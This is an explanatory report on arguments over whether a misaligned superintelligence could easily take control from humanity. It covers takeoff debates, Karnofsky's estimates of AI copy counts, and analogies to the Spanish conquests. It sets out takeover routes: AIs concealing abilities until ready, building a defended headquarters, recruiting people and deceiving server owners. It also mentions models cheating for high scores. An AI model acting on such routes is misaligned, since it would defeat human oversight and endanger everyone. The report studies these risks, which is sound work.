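# Could a misaligned superintelligence easily disempower humanity? The foom and doom arguments

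## The claim and its terms

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans, individually and collectively, in essentially all intellectual work. No such system exists. Some researchers think the first one could easily take control of the world from humanity, and that it may arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Others expect gradual progress in which defenders improve along with attackers, or doubt that intelligence gives so much power. The dispute is nicknamed "foom and doom". *Foom* is a sudden leap to superintelligence inside one project, before the rest of the world can respond, and *doom* is the loss of human control that pessimists expect to follow.

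Writers define superintelligence differently. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that he means an AI better than the best human at every mental task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) also reports a stricter definition, under which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters because an AI that outperforms every individual expert could still lose to governments, companies and armies that pool the work of millions.

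A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. "Misaligned" has several technical senses, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the one that matters for takeover, in which the system "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world".

### From the 2008 debate to the revival of 2025

The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote of machines that might "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control". The modern argument took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts. According to the foreword of the book that collects the posts, they disagreed about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson thought they could not. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano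 On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, AI would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a far quicker change, driven by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up the work on the next.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, a slow one years or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the disagreement into a rough formula:

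rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. The formula yields no numbers, but it shows that a takeoff can be fast for two reasons. The effort may increase sharply, as it would if AI systems took over the research, or further improvement may turn out to be easy.

By the mid-2020s most safety researchers expected large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, to improve fairly smoothly. In June 2025 the safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out to revive an older scenario of sudden takeoff, or "foom". *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The system appears in a world much like today's and does not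 care whether humans live or die, and human extinction soon follows. Byrnes does not endorse every detail. For instance, he thinks foom could happen without recursive self-improvement, because he expects a new kind of AI with low recalcitrance, meaning that it takes little effort to improve. But he is much closer to believing the old scenario than his colleagues are. By his account, they rate it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

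Alarm about an AI takeover no longer depends on accepting that scenario. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, was for years the best-known defender of a smooth takeoff. In lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that the risk of a takeover remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

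### A chain of four premises

Taken apart, the claim that a misaligned superintelligence could easily disempower humanity has four links.

| Link | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Someone builds a misaligned superintelligence. | Measurements of AI progress; incidents in which present AI agents broke their limits |
| Timing | It arrives while the world's defences are much as they are now. | Arguments about takeoff; models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research |
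| Openings | The openings it finds are enough for a decisive strategic advantage. | Conceptual arguments, feasibility studies, experiments on the necessary abilities, incidents |
| No rescue | No rival AI or institution stops it in time. | Formal models of conflict, scenarios, the speed at which people noticed and contained incidents |

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position from which one actor could overcome all others if it chose to. Byrnes and others use "free energy" to mean openings such as insecure computers and persuadable people. Expert forecasts cover the whole chain at once, so readers can seldom tell from them which link a forecaster doubts. Plans to pause AI development target Creation and Timing, because they would delay the system or give defenders longer to prepare for it.

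The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. Someone who gave each link an 80 percent chance, granted the links before it, would give the whole about 41 percent. But the links are related. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, rivals have had no time to build a comparable system, so a person who accepts Timing has more reason to accept No rescue. The chain also describes only one route to disempowerment, so the world could still be unsafe if a link failed. Amadori and colleagues describe another route, in which people cede control bit by bit as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social functions.

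A survey of expert opinion by the same authors shows which premises people reject. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept that the first superintelligence would confer a decisive strategic advantage, but they expect its operators to stay in charge of it, so they reject Creation. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to automate much human work without letting anyone prevail over everyone else, which amounts to rejecting Openings. Pessimists often leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the reasoning of public speakers into steps. The most common pessimistic argument it found, made by 12 speakers, starts with misaligned goals, which lead to the pursuit of resources and then to the displacement of humanity. That argument has no step about how fast the AI arrives or what other AI systems are doing at the time.

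Even the full chain establishes only what a superintelligence *could* do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, but argues that catastrophe is still not inevitable, because the AI would have to choose between stealing from people and trading with them.

This report assumes misalignment, because the question is what would follow from it. The main reason to expect misalignment is the way developers train AI systems. Training rewards a system for behaving as the trainer wants, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so the trainer does not learn which of them the system has acquired. Christiano's lectures describe recent observations that models trained for high scores increasingly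 cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. The main reason for doubt is that a system's goals can be unknown without conflicting with human ones. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) acknowledges that training on human feedback has brought chatbots roughly into line with what their users want. Nobody has shown that this must fail at higher levels of ability. Rendall and colleagues call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would clash with human ones. If they did, the system could do harm without malice or consciousness, simply by using up resources that people depend on.

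### What "easily" could mean

An "easy" takeover could mean one that takes little time, little preparation, or little capability beyond the human level. Evidence that a takeover would be easy in one of these senses may not be evidence that it would be easy in another.

In the scenario that Byrnes retells, takeover is easy in the sense that it is quick, with extinction following soon after the AI exists. His own claim is about preparation. He believes that AI systems could wipe out humans and then run the world by themselves "after very little prep work". He contrasts this with a slower story in which AI manoeuvres into power and the world keeps building chips and robots for a few decades before humans die out. Takeover in the slower story takes a long time, but no single step has to be hard.

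Byrnes finds his claim more plausible if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AI systems at human level and human speed. The capability he describes depends more on the number of systems than on how intelligent each one is. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said there is a real chance that, within six to 18 months, there will be AI systems that humanity would find very hard to beat if the systems chose to fight. On that timetable, they would be near successors of present systems.

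The three trade off against one another. A vastly capable agent might need hardly any time, while a human-level one might need to spend years quietly gaining power. Experiments on current models bear mostly on capability, because they show how much of the work of a takeover a system well short of superintelligence can already do. A study finding that any takeover must last decades would undermine only the reading of "easily" that concerns time.

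### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

*Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. *Takeover* is disempowerment caused by AI systems acting to gain control. Christiano uses "takeover" in nearly this way. In El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he describes a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. He treats mass death as a separate matter, reasonably likely during the transition or soon after it. Soares makes the stronger claim that the most likely result of building superintelligence is that literally everybody dies.

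Much of the published scepticism concerns extinction, and it does not carry over. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues asked whether AI could kill every last human being. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he gives one of the calculations: a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By that test humanity survives. But the survivors would be one in ten thousand of today's population, scattered and without working states or armies, and an AI that had kept its own machines running would face no serious opposition. The same figure that counts against extinction describes a world in which humans have lost control. (Vermeer's team did go on to judge pandemics a plausible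 extinction threat, since a combination of pathogens might come close to 100 percent lethality.)

Some obstacles to human extinction may even be reasons to expect an AI to disempower people without killing them all. Vermeer lists the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. An AI that still depended on human workers for its electricity would have a motive to keep them alive, but no motive to leave them in charge.

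Human extinction caused by AI would entail disempowerment, but AI could also disempower humanity without causing extinction, so disempowerment is at least as probable as extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that forecasters' median estimates for total extinction are around 5 percent, and that they assign significantly higher probabilities to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

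### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People who argue that humanity would be easy to overpower sometimes say that "the world is vulnerable". The phrase recalls a narrower hypothesis from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

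The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. A stricter version replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. Bostrom takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true,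 but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He sorts vulnerabilities by what drives the damage:

- In Type-1, destruction becomes too easy. Had a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery been enough for a nuclear bomb, some of the many people able to make one would have used it.
- In Type-2a, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them, as when whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation.
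- In Type-2b, a great many actors each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one.
- In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk. Even well-coordinated developers would go ahead, and they would be wrong.

Creating a misaligned superintelligence would be a Type-2a case if rival companies or states each saw the danger but built it anyway for fear of losing a race, and a Type-0 case if everyone sincerely but mistakenly judged the system safe. Nielsen calls takeover by a rogue superintelligence the most discussed instance of the hypothesis, but he thinks this attention is misplaced. He sees the deeper danger as the power such systems confer, whether humans or machines end up wielding it.

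The looser claim, that today's world is vulnerable, differs from Bostrom's hypothesis in its date, adversary and outcome. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a level of technology that humanity may reach at an unknown time, and the actors who do the damage have recognisably human motives. The looser claim concerns present defences against one kind of agent, far more capable than the people who built those defences. Its outcome is a permanent loss of control, which 15 percent mortality would not by itself amount to. Either claim can be true without the other. Even if no possible technology makes mass destruction easy, a superintelligence could still break into most of the world's computers. Or there may be a technology that would destroy civilisation by default but that nobody will discover for a century, while present institutions would hold up well against a hostile AI. The looser claim is easier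 to investigate because it concerns computers, laws and people that already exist.

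## The case that today's world leaves many openings

Byrnes calls such openings *free energy*, a physics term for energy still available to do work. He took the phrase from Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. His examples in *Foom & Doom 1* include profit that nobody has taken yet, computer chips that nobody has hacked into, secured or bid up to a very high rent, and people whom an AI could brainwash because nobody has brainwashed them first or taught them to resist. An opening closes when somebody exploits or defends it.

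The amount of free energy depends on the agent looking for it. Byrnes says the same environment may hold none for a human or a middling AI and a great deal for a superintelligence. It also depends on the agent's motives, since extorting people with the threat of a bioweapon is an opening only for an AI that does not care about human welfare or norms.

This makes free energy hard to measure. Security researchers can count the software flaws that people know how to exploit, but the claim is about flaws that only a more capable agent would find. A bank that has survived every human attack so far may still have flaws that such an agent could exploit.

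The chip example is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power. By Byrnes's definition, buyers have used up a little of the free energy in chips. But 30 percent is a modest rise, and a high price hinders only an AI that intends to pay. Stopping an AI that steals computing time depends on how well the owners guard their machines and how soon they notice the theft.

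### Would weaker AIs use up the openings first?

Byrnes thinks lesser AIs will not exploit or close most of the openings before a superintelligence arrives. Even if middling AIs spread around the world and spent five years taking whatever profits and jobs were within their ability, a superintelligence, which he pictures as a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, would then find openings they had missed and outbid or crush them. Adding a stage of genius-level AI in between makes no difference in his view, because at least one of the three steps would release enough free energy to overwhelm everything that came before. He says the same of five steps.

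The argument works if the total gap is enormous and AI crosses it in few steps. Suppose a superintelligence could get a million times as much power out of today's world as people can. If that gap were spread evenly over five steps, each new generation of AI could get about 16 times as much power as the one before, and might well overwhelm it. With 20 steps, the factor would be about two. With 100 steps, each generation would have an edge of only 15 percent over the last, and would face older AIs that already held most of the chips and money. Nobody knows the real size of the gap. However large it is, enough steps would make each one harmless, so the dispute is about how many steps there will be.

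Byrnes more or less accepts this. He says that changing his conclusion would take far more gradualism than he finds plausible, because he expects a sudden takeoff, probably with nobody deploying the new kind of AI before it becomes superintelligent. His case for Openings therefore depends on his case for Timing, and a reader who expects steady progress has no reason to accept it.

The number of developers who reach each new level of ability at about the same time also matters. If a dozen companies reach one within the same month, their systems will compete for whatever openings it reveals. Byrnes expects the first system to pull ahead anyway, since an AI that steals some chips can use them to go after more. Whether it does depends on whether it can turn openings into further power before the others catch up.

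Christiano gave the best-known reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects AIs that serve human interests to take up the "free energy", or unexploited opportunities, that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. They would take the jobs, so a misaligned AI could earn little from its labour. They would repair the flaws in computers or, at worst, break into any vulnerable machine before a hostile system could. They would improve military and police technology, and help governments negotiate and enforce limits on destructive technologies.

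In Christiano's view, no single act has to save the world. Byrnes also considers a rescue in which one AI system hacks into every data centre on Earth, strengthens their security and then deletes itself. But he points out that such a system would have a decisive strategic advantage, so the plan would depend on its being trustworthy. Christiano's many small improvements avoid that problem.

Christiano has two reasons for expecting the helpful AIs to come early enough. He argues that by the time one AI can overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, other AIs will already have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways". He also doubts that an AI could conceal its abilities while waiting for a chance to strike, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that training would weed out a system that held back.

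His reply has weaknesses even if he is right about the order of events. An intelligent attacker looks for the weakest point, so closing nine openings out of ten may remove much less than nine tenths of the danger. Human conflict also doesn't prepare people for every threat. Great powers constantly spy on each other and have learned to guard their secrets, but none wants to release a plague that would kill its own population, so they have had less reason to build defences against one. And a highly efficient economy may have few spare suppliers when something breaks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is among those who think defenders can do much better than these worries suggest.

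The larger problem is that the AIs consuming the free energy have to be aligned. If the usual training methods produce misaligned systems, the AIs that have taken the jobs, guard the computers and fly the drones may be misaligned too. The openings would then be closed to outsiders but available to the AIs that people rely on for protection. Christiano takes this possibility seriously, and says in the same post that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance.

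He also grants that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. So he and Byrnes largely agree about what a misaligned superintelligence could do, but disagree about what else would exist when it arrived.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that AIs could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, that tries to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such a population, and about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

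The numbers come from a feature of how developers build AI. Training a system takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI already owns the hardware to run a great many. Karnofsky takes his inputs from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates what human-level AI would require by comparing it with the brain. He assumes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each running copy:

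10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent hardware for more copies.

Real training runs have been much smaller. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any of them was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

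5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 years

On those figures the developer could run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one large technology company. Karnofsky's total is two thousand times larger. This does not refute him, because his calculation describes an AI built in about 2036, and his training figure is ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available even then. But the number of copies depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives, and there would be far fewer at the start if someone managed to build it with the training runs of 2025.

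Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run a copy is ten times his, which would cut the 160,000 to 16,000. Other evidence suggests that his figure is too high. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could use about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to run its models, enough at the time to produce about 19 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people.

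But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AIs can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. That lowers the total to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 days of computation on OpenAI's hardware, would run the equivalent of about a million workers for a year.

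However, these "workers" are equivalent to people only on tasks the AIs can already do, and GPT-5 could not do everything a human employee does.

The size of a training run is a poor guide to how many copies a developer could run. Spread over a year, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would keep only about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy at full speed. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the world had 12 to 16 million in operation. Chips running language models usually reach only 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. Even at those speeds, the world's AI chips could have run between 6 and 48 million copies at once, based on Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs.

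| Computing power | Cost of running one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP over a year (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 300 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 16,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over a year | Epoch AI's count of tokens | 1 million |
| All AI chips operating at the end of 2025 | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 6 to 48 million |

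The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it could run 300 million copies sometime between 2027 and 2029, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without transforming the economy. Other forecasts also reach the tens of millions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. *Counting AGIs* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

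All of these figures could be too high for the first human-level systems. Developers now get better answers from their models by letting them compute for longer. An AI that matched top experts only when given this extra time would be expensive to run, so its developer might be able to run only a few copies.

To disempower humanity, even hundreds of millions of AI copies would have to work together and avoid being switched off. Karnofsky assumes that they cooperate, because he is asking what would happen if they did. If they do not, rival companies' AIs could hold one another in check. He suggests that the AIs would try to avoid being switched off by setting up a headquarters where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They could recruit people to rent the buildings, or fool a company into thinking that its servers were doing ordinary work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons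 or human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky admits that this is speculative. The weak point is the period before the headquarters can defend itself, when the AIs depend on machines that other people own and could disconnect. Hundreds of millions of copies would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than a single program. He answers that a modest amount of safe property could house a large population, and that the AIs could behave well until they were ready. He compares this to civil wars, which have some warning signs, but in which people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to win together.

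Karnofsky thinks that running very few human-level AIs would still be dangerous, because it would leave what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If most of the world's chips were doing something else, a single escaped AI could rent or hack some of them, copy itself, earn money and buy more. Christiano proposes closing this opening by using the chips to run AIs that people trust. That would also create the large population of AIs that Karnofsky fears, so the proposal's safety depends on whether the trust is justified.

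### "Takeover Not Required"

An AI that already ran the power grid and the financial system would not need to break into them. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series whose contributors speak only for themselves, predicts that people will hand over such systems "willingly and enthusiastically". The most dangerous AI will almost by definition be the most powerful one available. It will also do the most tasks best, so companies and governments will already have connected it to whatever makes money or saves lives.

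The essay's evidence is what people have done so far. Early safety researchers debated how strictly developers would isolate an advanced AI, and whether they would cut it off from every network. In practice, developers trained their models on the contents of the internet and let them write and run code, often with little supervision, because doing so worked. In 2016 Google used an AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and a company that makes a saving like that then plans around it.

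Competition then puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation until it understands it, while the other does whatever its AI suggests. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more. The example assumes that nobody requires the second firm to check the recommendations. Airlines don't compete by skipping inspections, because regulators require all of them to carry them out. A similar rule for AI would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

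The last part of the argument is that people will be unwilling to switch the AI off because of the damage it would do. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the United States government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. New York's 2003 power failure lasted 29 hours and led to as many as 90 deaths. The Texas failure of 2021 killed about 700 people. A government that wanted to disconnect AI from the economy would have to propose doing comparable damage on purpose, because of a danger that many experts would dispute.

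The essay expects removing AI to do more harm with each generation. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means letting 100 more people die each week. But the hospital could usually go back to the previous year's model, if it trusted that one, and lose only the latest improvement. The argument is strongest where every available model has the same fault, or where nobody has kept the old one working.

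The essay may also underrate what governments will do when they are frightened. When COVID spread in the spring of 2020, many of them closed large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost. Yet Christiano says the pandemic made him less confident that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very high stakes. In 2019 he had put the chance at about even. People could also see the hospitals filling up in 2020, while a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was ready to act would give governments no such evidence.

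Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a related danger they call *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions cannot function without human work. If AIs do the work more cheaply, that second reason disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them richer. Anyone who insists on keeping humans involved loses to competitors who do not.

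Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did exactly as its user asked. MIRI's essay, by contrast, describes an AI that eventually turns against people, and the handover only puts it in a better position to do so. The economist Tyler Cowen and others have objected to the gradual version, arguing that humans would own the AIs and so control them. Its defenders reply that owners will give their AIs more and more freedom to act, for the same reason the second investment firm stops checking its trades. Gradual disempowerment would not itself be a takeover, but it would make one easier, since a misaligned superintelligence that appeared halfway through would find much of the economy already running without people.

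The handover does not fit easily with the sudden arrival that Byrnes expects. It requires years in which people come to depend on ever better AIs, but his superintelligence appears before anyone has deployed its predecessors. So dependence on AI creates the openings if progress is gradual, and unprepared defences create them if it is sudden. Neither argument shows that the openings would be large enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and many writers turn to analogies on this point.

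### Chess and chimpanzees

A chess novice who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. People who fear a superintelligence use this comparison when asked to explain in detail how it would win. They say that if they could predict its plan, they would be as good at planning as it is. MIRI's essay adds that even the best Go players do not understand many of the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game.

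The chess analogy supports only a limited conclusion, because both players in chess start with equal forces, see the whole board and know all the rules, so only skill decides the game. A superintelligence would start with little or nothing, against opponents who own the factories and the power stations. It could not see everything they were doing, and it might have to run slow physical experiments to learn what it could not work out by thought alone. A novice is right to expect to lose an equal game against a grandmaster, but he cannot infer from this how he would do if the grandmaster began with only a king and a few pawns.

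Board games also offer evidence about whether people would get any warning. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs both took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. People therefore had years to watch Go programs improve, even though a single training run could be much faster. One version of AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the very best between its 15th and 40th hours of training. Greenblatt warns that such timings can mislead, and he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

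Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions, mostly made by people who want land or timber and bear the chimpanzees no ill will. The two species are close relatives, so a fairly small biological difference seems to have produced an enormous difference in power. Byrnes uses a similar point to argue that a simple core of intelligence is still to be discovered. He says that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet the human brain enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky misapplies the comparison with primates when he uses it to predict sharp jumps in ability.

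The comparison between humans and chimpanzees leaves out how intelligence led to power. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, and for most of that time people lived in small bands without metal tools. They became so powerful because they built up knowledge and passed it on, and because there were more people to use it. One modern human alone in a forest with a troop of chimpanzees would be in danger. This suggests that intelligence takes a very long time to produce power. But an AI would not start from nothing, because it would learn most of what humans have written down during its training, and it could copy itself in minutes. It would also have opponents who could study it, pass laws about it and switch it off, none of which chimpanzees could do to people.

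### Cortés and Pizarro

Unlike those comparisons, the Spanish conquests in the Americas pitted humans against humans, and the winners began with very little. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo does not think their weapons can explain this, since armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He attributes much of their success to cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he suspects came from experience, and concludes that an AI with a similar edge might not need godlike technology to take over.

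By Kokotajlo's own figures, however, about 1,000 Spanish troops took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 99 percent of the army was native. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and some had considered rebelling before Cortés reached them. Pizarro arrived just after one claimant to the Inca throne had defeated his brother in a civil war. Macmillan's history textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* says historians point to a combination of causes, including Spanish boldness, firearms and horses, and divisions within the empires.

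Disease also helped, though people disagree about how much. Another textbook passage, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan as much to the smallpox that swept the city in 1521 as to Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo thinks smallpox mattered less. It arrived only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fought his way out of the city, it also struck Cortés's native allies, and he still had to beat a huge army of determined defenders. In Peru, disease mattered earlier. An epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

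Critics add that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or the Incas. Africans had long lived with the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that even if the American empires had lost nine tenths of their strength, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders on paper.

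He also gives an example in which plague and civil war played no part. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against states that sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso set out to control trade, and he did not conquer the region's great empires. His success shows that a small force can capture valuable positions from a much larger opponent, but not that it can conquer that opponent.

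The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small group with modest advantages can come to rule a large society, but poor evidence that it can do so when that society is healthy and united. Whether they were easy depends on whether "easily" means quickly or with few resources. Cortés needed two years, but the Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Neither man needed many men or much equipment from home.

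If an AI followed the same path, it would begin by helping some people against others. Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the side with the advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. The world has many rivalries that an AI could exploit, and a government or company that accepted its help might see only a chance to defeat an enemy. People today have one advantage over Cortés's allies, because they can read about how that alliance ended. After the fall of Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, including their allies' lands.

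## Formal models of when a stronger agent wins

The Spaniards had a reason to keep their new subjects alive, who supported them with labour and tribute. The economist Henry Thompson thinks a superintelligence might have a similar reason. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* he uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a misaligned superintelligence would do better by robbing people than by trading with them. The superintelligence in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own.

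### Robbing, taxing and trading

Thompson begins with humans who can still punish the superintelligence, and then weakens their position three times.

While governments are strong enough to punish, the superintelligence gets S if it steals zinc and nobody responds, E if it buys zinc, and −P if it steals and a government fines it or cuts off its electricity. Thompson assumes that S > E > −P, so the superintelligence will buy zinc whenever it expects theft to be punished. It should expect that only if punishing the theft would cost the government less than the theft did. For example, a government would not punish a $1 million theft if doing so would cost $10 million.

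The superintelligence in this game can trade or steal, but it cannot attack the government's ability to punish, which is a large omission. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side may then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

Next, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each dominant in its own area. People who lose everything can move their production to a rival's territory. If the superintelligence robs them, it gets S once and a smaller amount, s, in every later year. If it "skims", taking little enough that people stay, it gets T every year. How it compares the two depends on its patience, which Thompson represents by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A unit of zinc next year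 is worth δ units today. The superintelligence skims if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is the discounted loss when people leave, and the right-hand side is the extra zinc it would gain by robbing them now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it skims when δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. With δ at 0.9, skimming is worth 400 in total and robbery 190. With δ at 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and robbery 110, so it robs them.

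This protection fails if people cannot leave, if the AIs collude, or if one becomes far stronger than the others. A superintelligence that can defy any government might well be able to close a border. Thompson also has to assume that the rival would take less than the local superintelligence does.

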